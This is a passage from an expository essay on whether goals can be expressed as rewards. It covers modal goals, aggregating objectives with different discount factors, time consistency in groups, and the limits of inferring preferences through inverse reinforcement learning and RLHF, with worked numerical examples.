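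Skalse and Abate conclude that ordinary rewards cannot capture modal goals satisfactorily. To write the reward, a designer would have to list every place from which the robot can get back, but reinforcement learning is meant to let an agent learn in an environment nobody has mapped. They also explain why an engineer might want a modal goal. A robot that learns in a simulation to avoid places from which it could quickly get into danger has some margin of safety if the real risks are greater than the simulated ones.

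These are good reasons not to rely on a fixed reward, but they do not refute the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis says that a suitable reward exists, not that a designer can write it down before seeing the building. Skalse and Abate's own suggestion for solving modal tasks supports this reply. While learning its main job, the robot would also learn a value V for each place, which is high if it can get back to the dock from there and zero if it cannot. The reward for moving to a new state s′ would then be

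main reward × tanh(V(s′))

where tanh is a function that is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values. The robot would get nothing for entering a place from which it could not return. Skalse and Abate only sketch this method and have not tested it. But an agent that used it would still be maximising a sum of single numbers, which would be calculated partly from what it had learned about the building.

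Modal goals fit less easily into Bowling and colleagues' account, in which a goal is a preference between histories. A history records what the robot did, not what it could have done. Their theorem covers the dock goal only if the designer's observations include whether the robot's way back is open.

### Does memory save the hypothesis or empty it?

Bowling and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis holds trivially if the reward may depend on the entire history, because the first four axioms are enough in that case. This version could seem empty, since such a reward, like R_π, can make any behaviour optimal.

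As a claim about goals, however, the hypothesis still has content, because it excludes the friend's rule about expected totals, the constraint on an average and the penalty on variance. But all of this content comes from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. With unlimited memory, the reward hypothesis is only the claim that goals are expected utilities over histories, and calling the changes in utility "rewards" adds nothing to this claim.

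In practice, a reward is useful as a signal an agent can learn from, but whether the agent can learn from it depends on how much it has to remember. If Ana eats fruit or cake on each of thirty evenings, there are more than a billion possible records of the month but only 31 possible counts of fruit. An agent that needs only the count will often meet the same situation again and can learn from it, while one that needs the full record almost never will. Adding memory therefore keeps the hypothesis true in a useful form when a short summary is enough, as it is for the apples or Ana's lunch. When the agent needs the full history, a reward may exist in principle but be of little use for learning.

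Designers can also replace Markov rewards with another notation, but there is no obvious choice. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives by the policy orderings that each can express. Among these, *reward machines*, which have a finite memory and change their reward function as events occur, can express some tasks that linear temporal logic cannot, and vice versa. The most expressive notations can state everything that the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to optimise in general.

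## Can several objectives be combined into one reward?

In Skalse and Abate's version of Harsanyi's theorem, a Markov reward can combine several objectives only by adding them up with fixed weights. The theorem assumes that all the objectives share one discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that a weighted sum can give very bad results when the objectives have different discount factors.

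People often discount the future at different rates. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50 per cent longer than he will, which gives the couple a reason to disagree about saving. AI researchers also use separate discount factors. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) allows one for each objective in its formal description of the agents' training tasks.

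### An agent that never starts work

In Pitis's example, an agent spends each day either playing or working. A day of play earns 0.5 points on a play score, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 points on a work score, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent wants to maximise the sum of the two discounted scores.

| Plan | Play score | Work score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
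| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.5 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next morning the agent faces the same choice, and if it keeps no record of the past, it calculates the same four totals and makes the same plan. It therefore plays every day and gets 1.00, the worst result in the table. Anyone watching would see no sign that it cares about work.

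Hyperbolic discounting made Ana break her promises in a similar way. Here, though, both scores use an ordinary constant discount factor, and an agent with only one of the scores would never change its plan, so the inconsistency comes from adding them together.

Giving both scores the same discount factor would make the agent consistent, but whatever the factor, its best plan would be to play every day, because a day of play earns more than a day of work. No Markov reward can make "play once, then work" the only best plan, because the agent's situation is the same every morning.

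### Why no single discount factor fits

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He starts with conditions that seem reasonable for any agent with several objectives:

- The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms hold for each objective and for the combination.
- *Dynamic consistency* holds, meaning that if one plan for tomorrow onwards is better than another as seen from today, it is still better when tomorrow comes.
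- *Pareto indifference* holds, meaning that if two plans are equally good by every objective, they are equally good overall.

Together with some technical conditions, these rule out a Markov reward for the combination when the objectives are Markov but may have different discount factors.

We can see why by trying to build such a reward for two objectives. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of a course of events by each objective. If the first day is t and the future after it is F, then

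V₁(t, F) = r₁(t) + γ₁V₁(F)

V₂(t, F) = r₂(t) + γ₂V₂(F)

By Harsanyi's argument, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference make the combined value V a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, apart from a constant. Substituting the two equations gives

V(t, F) = (terms without F) + w₁γ₁V₁(F) + w₂γ₂V₂(F)

If the combination also has a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ, then V(t, F) = r(t) + γV(F). An agent without memory uses the same weights tomorrow as today, so this becomes

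V(t, F) = (terms without F) + γw₁V₁(F) + γw₂V₂(F)

The two expressions must be equal for every possible future. If there are enough different futures to vary V₁(F) and V₂(F) separately, and both weights are nonzero, γ must equal both γ₁ and γ₂. For the agent above, γ would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9, which is impossible. One of the weights must therefore be zero, which means the agent ignores either play or work.

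### Letting the weights change

The argument fails if tomorrow's weights can differ from today's. Pitis's next theorem shows that the conditions can then all hold, as long as the weights change according to the rule

new weight on objective i = old weight × γᵢ/γ

The agent's reward for a day is the weighted sum of that day's points on each score, using the current weights. If both weights start at 1 and the combined discount factor γ is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1, while the weight on play is multiplied by 5/9 each day.

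| Day | Weight on play | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The agent plays on the first day and works every day after that. On the second morning, with values discounted to the first day, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68. So the agent keeps to its plan and gets the full 3.20.

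This takes very little memory. In general the agent stores one extra number for each objective, but here it only has to count the days because the discount factors are constant. Some other goals need a running total of past rewards, which is harder to provide. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) explains that an agent that keeps such a total needs reward information even after training, though a learned model of the expected rewards could supply it.

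### What consistency costs

The agent now keeps its promises, but its first-day preferences determine everything it does later. By the eleventh day, it would stop work to play only if a day of play were worth more than 107 points, instead of the usual 0.5. If an old friend visited that day, the agent would almost certainly turn the friend away, because on the first day it cared very little about fun so far ahead.

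When the objectives belong to different people, the most patient person gains influence and everyone else loses it. The agent's choice on a given day also depends on when it started. If someone restarted it on the eleventh day and reset its weights to 1, it would play that day, although nothing about play or work had changed.

Pitis also discusses *historical discounting*, which discounts the past as well as the future. A simple way to apply this here would be for the agent to use its preferences from every day so far, giving older ones less weight. Under its preferences from k days ago, a day of play today is worth 0.5 × 0.5ᵏ and a day of work is worth 0.3 × 0.9ᵏ. The agent adds up the weighted values for each activity and picks the one with the higher total.

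| Which preferences count | When the agent starts work |
|---|---|
| Only those of the first day | Day 2 |
| Those of every day so far, equally | Day 4 |
| Each day's, at 80 per cent of the following day's | Day 5 |
| Only today's | Never |

The two middle rows are compromises. The agent starts work only after putting it off more than once, so it gives up some consistency to keep its first day from determining what it does later.

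The combined discount factor γ also has to be chosen, and Pitis leaves that choice open as a normative question. With a fixed set of objectives and starting weights, γ has no effect on behaviour, because a lower γ increases the later weights by exactly enough to compensate. It matters if a new objective is added later. On the second day, the weights on play and work are 0.56 and 1 if γ is 0.9, but 1 and 1.8 if γ is 0.5. A new objective with a weight of 1 would therefore influence behaviour much more if γ is 0.9.

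### Couples, twins and oil

Economists had already found the same difficulty in groups. Jackson and Yariv imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, who choose whatever gives them the highest total utility. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. If both offers are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15, but when the day arrives they will prefer the 10.

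Jackson and Yariv prove that this does not depend on adding up utilities. If the members of a group discount the future at different rates, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and does not just follow one member must be time-inconsistent. They suggest that this could also explain some inconsistency in individuals, if a person's choices combine several motives with different degrees of patience. Zuber (2011) similarly shows in *The aggregation of preferences* that a group that respects unanimity can both ignore the past and be consistent over time only under strict conditions, which people's real preferences are unlikely to meet.

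Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that groups can be consistent. They distinguish *time consistency* (sticking to the best plan) from *time invariance* (ranking future plans the same way whatever the date). A person with a constant discount factor has both properties, so we cannot tell from her choices which one matters. A group whose members discount differently has to give up one, and Jackson and Yariv's proof assumes that it keeps time invariance. If the group keeps time consistency instead, each member's weight must change in proportion to their discount factor, the rule Pitis later derived for objectives.

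Millner and Heal's best argument for consistency is a story about twins. Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient, inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved hers. A time-invariant planner would look only at the future, treat the sisters' claims as equal, and give Ada some of Bertha's savings, while a consistent planner would leave the savings alone. They expect most people to find taking Bertha's savings unfair.

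Their other example is a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. In each period, the people then alive decide how much to extract, and some care more than others about their descendants. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes this case better, because each generation will decide by its own views, with no vote from earlier generations. They do not claim that the country ought to decide this way, but the example makes it harder to insist that the first period's preferences should always determine later decisions. The agent that plays or works seems closer to the twins example, since the same agent bears the consequences throughout, while an AI system that served a whole country for a century would be closer to the oil example.

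The evidence on what people do is mixed. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, volunteers chose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the volunteers favoured the present the way Constantine and Patience do, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent by the researchers' definition. Millner and Heal object that these volunteers made only one-off choices, whereas a proper test would ask people to plan, let some time pass and then ask again. They point instead to a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. It strongly rejected the model in which a household shares one discount factor and keeps fixed weights, and found considerable support for a consistent model with changing weights.

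### Planning for a future self who will not cooperate

An agent could also accept that its later selves will disagree with it and plan accordingly. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) takes this approach to an agent whose discount factor changes over time. It looks for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no self can do better by changing its own choice, given what the later selves will do. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) applies an equilibrium method to groups deciding when to stop something.

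Foresight alone would not help the agent that puts off work. Playing today adds 0.5 and working adds 0.3 whatever its later selves do, so it plays. It could do better if later selves reacted to the past, for example by working only as long as every earlier self had worked and otherwise playing forever. Working today would then be worth 3.00 and playing 1.00, so today's self would work. This solution needs memory too, and it depends on a threat to abandon work for good after one lapse.

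### Which condition would a critic give up?

People who care about equality may reject Pareto indifference, even though it looks almost undeniable. Suppose Ana tosses a coin to decide which of her two nephews get cake. Under one arrangement, both get cake on heads and neither does on tails. Under the other, the first nephew gets cake on heads and the second gets it on tails. Each boy has an even chance of cake either way, so if each cares only about his own cake, both are indifferent. Ana may still prefer the first arrangement because neither boy will go without cake while the other eats. Counting equality as a third objective restores Pareto indifference, so the example seems to be a reason to list the objectives more carefully, not to drop the condition.

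Others would give up some of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Hamidi and Deacon argue that independence fails for an animal's drives because the drives work as constrained goals, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a limit that allows survival. They also reject completeness for the longer-term goal of surviving and reproducing. If they are right, combining objectives is a problem even without discounting, and changing the weights over time would not fix it.

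Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the value of a plan can still be calculated one step at a time without independence, given six axioms and a further technical assumption. The axioms cover a single decision maker whose tastes and attitudes to risk may depend on the past. They include completeness, transitivity, continuity and dynamic consistency. In place of independence, he assumes only that the ranking of uncertain futures does not depend on how much the person consumes today.

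Haskell also works out the minimum that such a person has to remember. Two pasts can share one entry in memory if they lead to the same physical situation and give every future plan the same value, and if both conditions still hold after any further shared step. By a test of this kind, the agent that plays or works needs to remember only its count of days. But because Haskell's theory concerns one person's preferences, it has no counterpart to Pareto indifference and provides no way to combine the preferences of several people.

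The oil example gives one reason to doubt dynamic consistency, and Jackson and Yariv describe the evidence on whether individuals are consistent over time as mixed. But a single agent that gives up dynamic consistency can end up with a result that is worse by its own standards every day. Giving up the requirement that the reward be Markov means the agent has to remember the date, which is a much smaller drawback. For one agent with several aims, that requirement therefore seems the easiest to abandon.

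### Counterexample or instance?

Sutton's reward hypothesis can still hold without that requirement. Once the state includes the number of days, the agent's reward on day n is 0.5 × (5/9)ⁿ⁻¹ for playing and 0.3 for working. This reward is a single number that depends only on the current state and action, and an agent that maximises its discounted sum will follow the best plan. Pitis's result therefore refutes only the narrower claim that the combined reward can always use the same state as the separate objectives.

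Other writers have blurred this distinction. Bowling and colleagues cite an earlier workshop paper, Pitis, Bailey and Ba's *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, as proof that some problems with several objectives "cannot be collapsed to a scalar objective". But that paper resolves its own impossibility result by letting the combined reward depend on the past, and such a reward is still a scalar. Bowling and colleagues also report Miura's (2022) proof that several separate Markov rewards can express strictly more goals than a single one can, and add that the extra goals violate at least one of their five axioms. In the example of the agent that plays or works, the goal violates the fifth axiom, and adding a day count fixes this.

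The axioms do not fix the starting values of the changing weights. In Bowling and colleagues' example of a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay a small reduction in risk is worth. These starting weights can matter as much as the discount factors. If the weight on work started at 2 instead of 1, a day of work would be worth 0.6 on the first day, compared with 0.5 for play, and the agent would never play.

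## If human goals do not fit a reward, what does inference recover?

Suppose Pitis's agent is a person called Farid, who plans every morning to start work tomorrow but plays every day. An observer who doesn't know his plans watches him for a year and assumes that he rationally maximises one Markov reward. A reward of 1 for play and 0 for work fits everything he does, so the observer concludes that Farid values play and might buy him more games. Yet each morning, when Farid totals his two scores, playing every day ranks worst of the four plans, and playing once and then working ranks best.

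Because the inferred reward predicts every choice Farid makes, the observer has no reason to suspect that the assumption about his goals was wrong.

### Three explanations of one year of play

Farid may like play better than work. He may have two objectives with different discount factors, as in Pitis's example. Or he may have one objective and discount it hyperbolically. Suppose that a day's work is worth −1 that day, for the effort, and 1.8 the next day, that play is worth 0, and that he values anything t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value. Working today is then worth −1 + 1.8/2 = −0.1, so he plays. Seen from today, working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 1.8/3 = 0.1, so he plans to work then, but the next morning the same calculation leads him to play again.

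To find out whether he simply likes play, the observer could ask Farid to make a binding choice today about what he does tomorrow.

| Explanation | Today | Binding choice for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Likes play better | Play | Play |
| Two objectives | Play (0.5 against 0.3) | Work (0.27 against 0.25) |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Play (0 against −0.1) | Work (0.1 against 0) |

If he chooses work, the observer still has to distinguish the last two explanations. One way is to offer him a choice unrelated to work, such as between a concert tonight and one tomorrow that he would enjoy 50% more. If he has two objectives, only the play score matters here, and its discount factor of 0.5 makes tonight's concert better (1 against 0.75). Delaying both concerts by ten days shrinks both values by the same factor, so he still prefers the earlier one. A hyperbolic discounter also prefers tonight's concert,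 but with a ten-day delay he compares 1/11 with 1.5/12 and prefers the later one.

Neither test is conclusive. Farid could change his mind about concerts without discounting hyperbolically if he enjoys them for several reasons that he discounts at different rates. Both tests also assume that he chooses sensibly in advance, which is an assumption about his planner.

### A defence that makes inference harder

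Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices depart from the von Neumann-Morgenstern model of rationality. Bowling and colleagues reply that this evidence does not refute the reward hypothesis, because their axioms apply to goals, not behaviour. For their theorem, they assume that all goals can be rationally expressed.

This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the goal harder to infer. If Farid's goal were whatever his behaviour showed, an observer could infer it directly, though for many people the result would violate the axioms. Once we separate the goal from the behaviour, the goal can satisfy the axioms however badly he behaves, but the observer has to work out how his actions depart from it before learning anything about what he wants. For example, if his goal is to play once and then work, he acts against it on 364 days of the year.

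The defence also leaves open which goal is his. On Monday he ranks working on Tuesday above playing on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he reverses the ranking. Each morning's ranking can satisfy the axioms, and a reward can express each one, but maximising the two rewards requires different actions.

### When the observer knows how a person discounts

An observer who suspects hyperbolic discounting can include it in the behavioural model, as Evans and colleagues did. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask how much such an observer could learn from unlimited data.

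In their example, a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, like Farid. Before joining, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining and exercising looks best. Once the person is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

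A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. With a constant discount factor, all three would behave the same way, because only constant discounting prevents the passage of time from reversing a preference. An observer of a hyperbolic discounter therefore has to know which type of person they are watching.

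Suppose the observer does know that the person is naive, as well as the exact discounting rule and the amount of noise (λ = 1). If the person joins 73 per cent of the time and, once a member, exercises 27 per cent of the time, at least two rewards still fit this behaviour.

| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
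| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, to the naive person | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising once a member | −16 + 15 = −1 | −1 |
| The same with a constant discount factor of 0.9 | −16 + 27 = 11 | −1 |

The last row matters to a helper who regards the change of mind as a mistake and so plans with a constant discount factor. That helper should encourage the first person to exercise and let the second go home, but the two people behave identically in this gym.

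Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general in environments that always end after a limited number of steps and in which actions affect what happens next. For any true reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under a constant discount factor γ. The only exception is when the person values a reward one step away at exactly γ times an immediate one. The observer here has made no error, unlike Emil's observer, who went wrong because of a small error in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the case of an observer who assumes the wrong kind of discounting.

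The theorem shows that a misleading reward exists, but that reward may be implausible, since few people join a gym because they enjoy being a member. Observing the person in a second environment could also help distinguish the two rewards. If the benefits took one step longer to arrive, exercising would be worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 to someone who wants to be fit, so they would almost never exercise. Someone who likes being a member would still exercise 27 per cent of the time. As with Ben's coffee, this comparison works only if the person plans the same way in both environments.

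### One reward for different circumstances

Inference can also go wrong when the data reflect several sets of preferences and the observer fits one reward to all of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data used to fit the reward, such as who answered or what standard they applied.

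In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students about college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. To use invented numbers, suppose 80 per cent of users are well off. Information about the grant is worth 0 to them and 10 to the others, and essay tips are worth 1 to everybody. The grant information is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the tips. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour the tips, so the standard method scores the tips log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 points higher.

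A better method could not fix this with the same data. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average value would be 0.4 and the tips really would be better on average, but everyone would give the same answers as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average values from comparisons alone.

They also prove that if the standard method compares every pair of options equally often, it ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons each option wins. This can give odd results even for one person. Suppose Ana ranks the foods fruit–tart–cake at breakfast and tart–cake–fruit in the evening. She answers 60 per cent of the questions at breakfast, and nobody records the time.

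| Food | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 60% against tart, 60% against cake | 60% |
| Tart | 40% against fruit, 100% against cake | 70% |
| Cake | 40% against fruit, 0% against tart | 20% |

The fitted reward ranks tart first, although most of Ana's answers favour fruit over tart and fruit over cake. If she had answered more than two thirds of the questions at breakfast, fruit would have ranked first. Her inferred preference therefore depends on when the researchers ask the questions.

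Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward still ranks options by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently. Ben's moods meet this condition, but Ana's evenings do not because they consistently make cake more attractive relative to fruit.

#### Detecting a mixture

One remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which people had judged half of the pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model was not given the standard used for each pair. The responses themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in its estimated scores when it was trained on helpfulness alone, 77 per cent when it was trained on harmlessness alone, and only 53 per cent when it was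 trained on the mixture. The drop was a sign that the data lacked some relevant information.

They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. One of the new models, which judged each answer by a score near the bottom of that answer's range, did so for 13 per cent and was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness. Using the low score is a useful precaution when one of the standards concerns safety. For Ana, it would favour whichever food neither her morning self nor her evening self strongly dislikes, a compromise the designer has chosen for her.

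### Learning several rewards

If a person has several objectives, an observer could try to infer a separate reward for each. Earlier methods often ask about one objective at a time, or assume that people combine their objectives before answering. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead show people two courses of events and allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They treat cases where people cannot choose as evidence that objectives conflict, though researchers commonly discard such cases as errors.

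In their model, the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of a score. For two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be how much better the first option is on each. The scores are

- first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: c|δ₁ − δ₂| + β

where α, β and c describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. The final score grows as the objectives disagree.

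Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and c is 0.7, and Ana compares a week of healthy meals with a week of her grandmother's recipes. If the healthy week is 3 points better for health and 3 points worse for recipes, the model predicts that she will call the weeks incomparable about 93 per cent of the time. If one week is 3 points better on both, the model predicts that she will prefer it 84 per cent of the time. No single reward could represent her inability to choose, but under this model it helps the observer learn what she cares about.

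However, this makes the learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a *convex* loss. A convex loss guarantees that if no small change to the model's settings would improve them, they are the best ones. Without that guarantee, a learning program may stop at poor settings. The observer must also know how many objectives there are. Even a perfect set of rewards for Ana would not include a rate of exchange between them, since she has none.

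*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends reward machines and temporal logic for goals that depend on history, and cites methods for learning both from human behaviour. But it warns that an observer who considers every possible utility function over histories will always find one that, like R_π, rewards whatever the person did. The observer therefore needs a class of goals large enough to include what the person wants but small enough to exclude such functions.

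### Is there a settled preference to find?

In the cases so far, people had definite preferences to infer, even if those preferences did not fit a single reward. Experiments on anchoring raise the possibility that people sometimes have no definite preference until somebody asks.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Each had a chance of actually having to buy something, so the answers had consequences. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Although their offers varied with an irrelevant number,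 more than 95 per cent of the students agreed that the keyboard was worth more than a cordless trackball.

One explanation is that they knew too little about the products. To test this, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant noise and asked how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered a price of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. The gap did not close over nine rounds, even though everyone had heard the noise. Both groups sensibly asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

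The size of the anchoring effect is uncertain. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that tried to repeat the experiment with ordinary goods and found only very weak anchoring, and none for simple gambles. A different team also reported a failure to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that its results were entirely consistent with the original. The threefold difference for keyboards probably exaggerates how easily irrelevant numbers change what people will pay.

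Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person's first choice of a given kind is partly arbitrary, and that the person remembers it and keeps later choices consistent with it. If so, even a smaller effect would matter for inference, because a shopper could pass Afriat's test perfectly without having had any stable preference to begin with. Ariely and colleagues link this to research on *constructed preferences*, including work by the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), which holds that preferences are often poorly defined until people have to make a decision.

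*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* develops this idea into an account of choice. People first evaluate options by separate standards, such as health or beauty, then weigh these against each other where they can, and then decide. The weighing depends on context and may leave some options unranked. On this account, utility functions are "at best, *approximate* representations of human preferences". A reward inferred from Ana's choices describes how she weighed the standards on those occasions, but it may not predict how she would weigh them elsewhere, or explain why.

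#### When an approximation is enough

An approximation may still be good enough for many purposes. A shopkeeper deciding whether to stock keyboards or trackballs could rely on the students' answers, since nearly all gave the same ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself accepts reward learning for narrow tasks and when people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Choosing a driving route seems to be such a task.

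The approximation is less reliable when a machine has to trade one kind of good against another, because the irrelevant number changed those judgements. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. A helper that had inferred this range could safely buy the bottle at $4 and refuse it at $60. At $20 it would have to ask, and the way it asked might affect the answer. In another experiment, people considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for hearing three different noises, some in rising order and some in falling order. By the third noise everyone had considered the same three amounts, but those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who started at 90 asked for 63.
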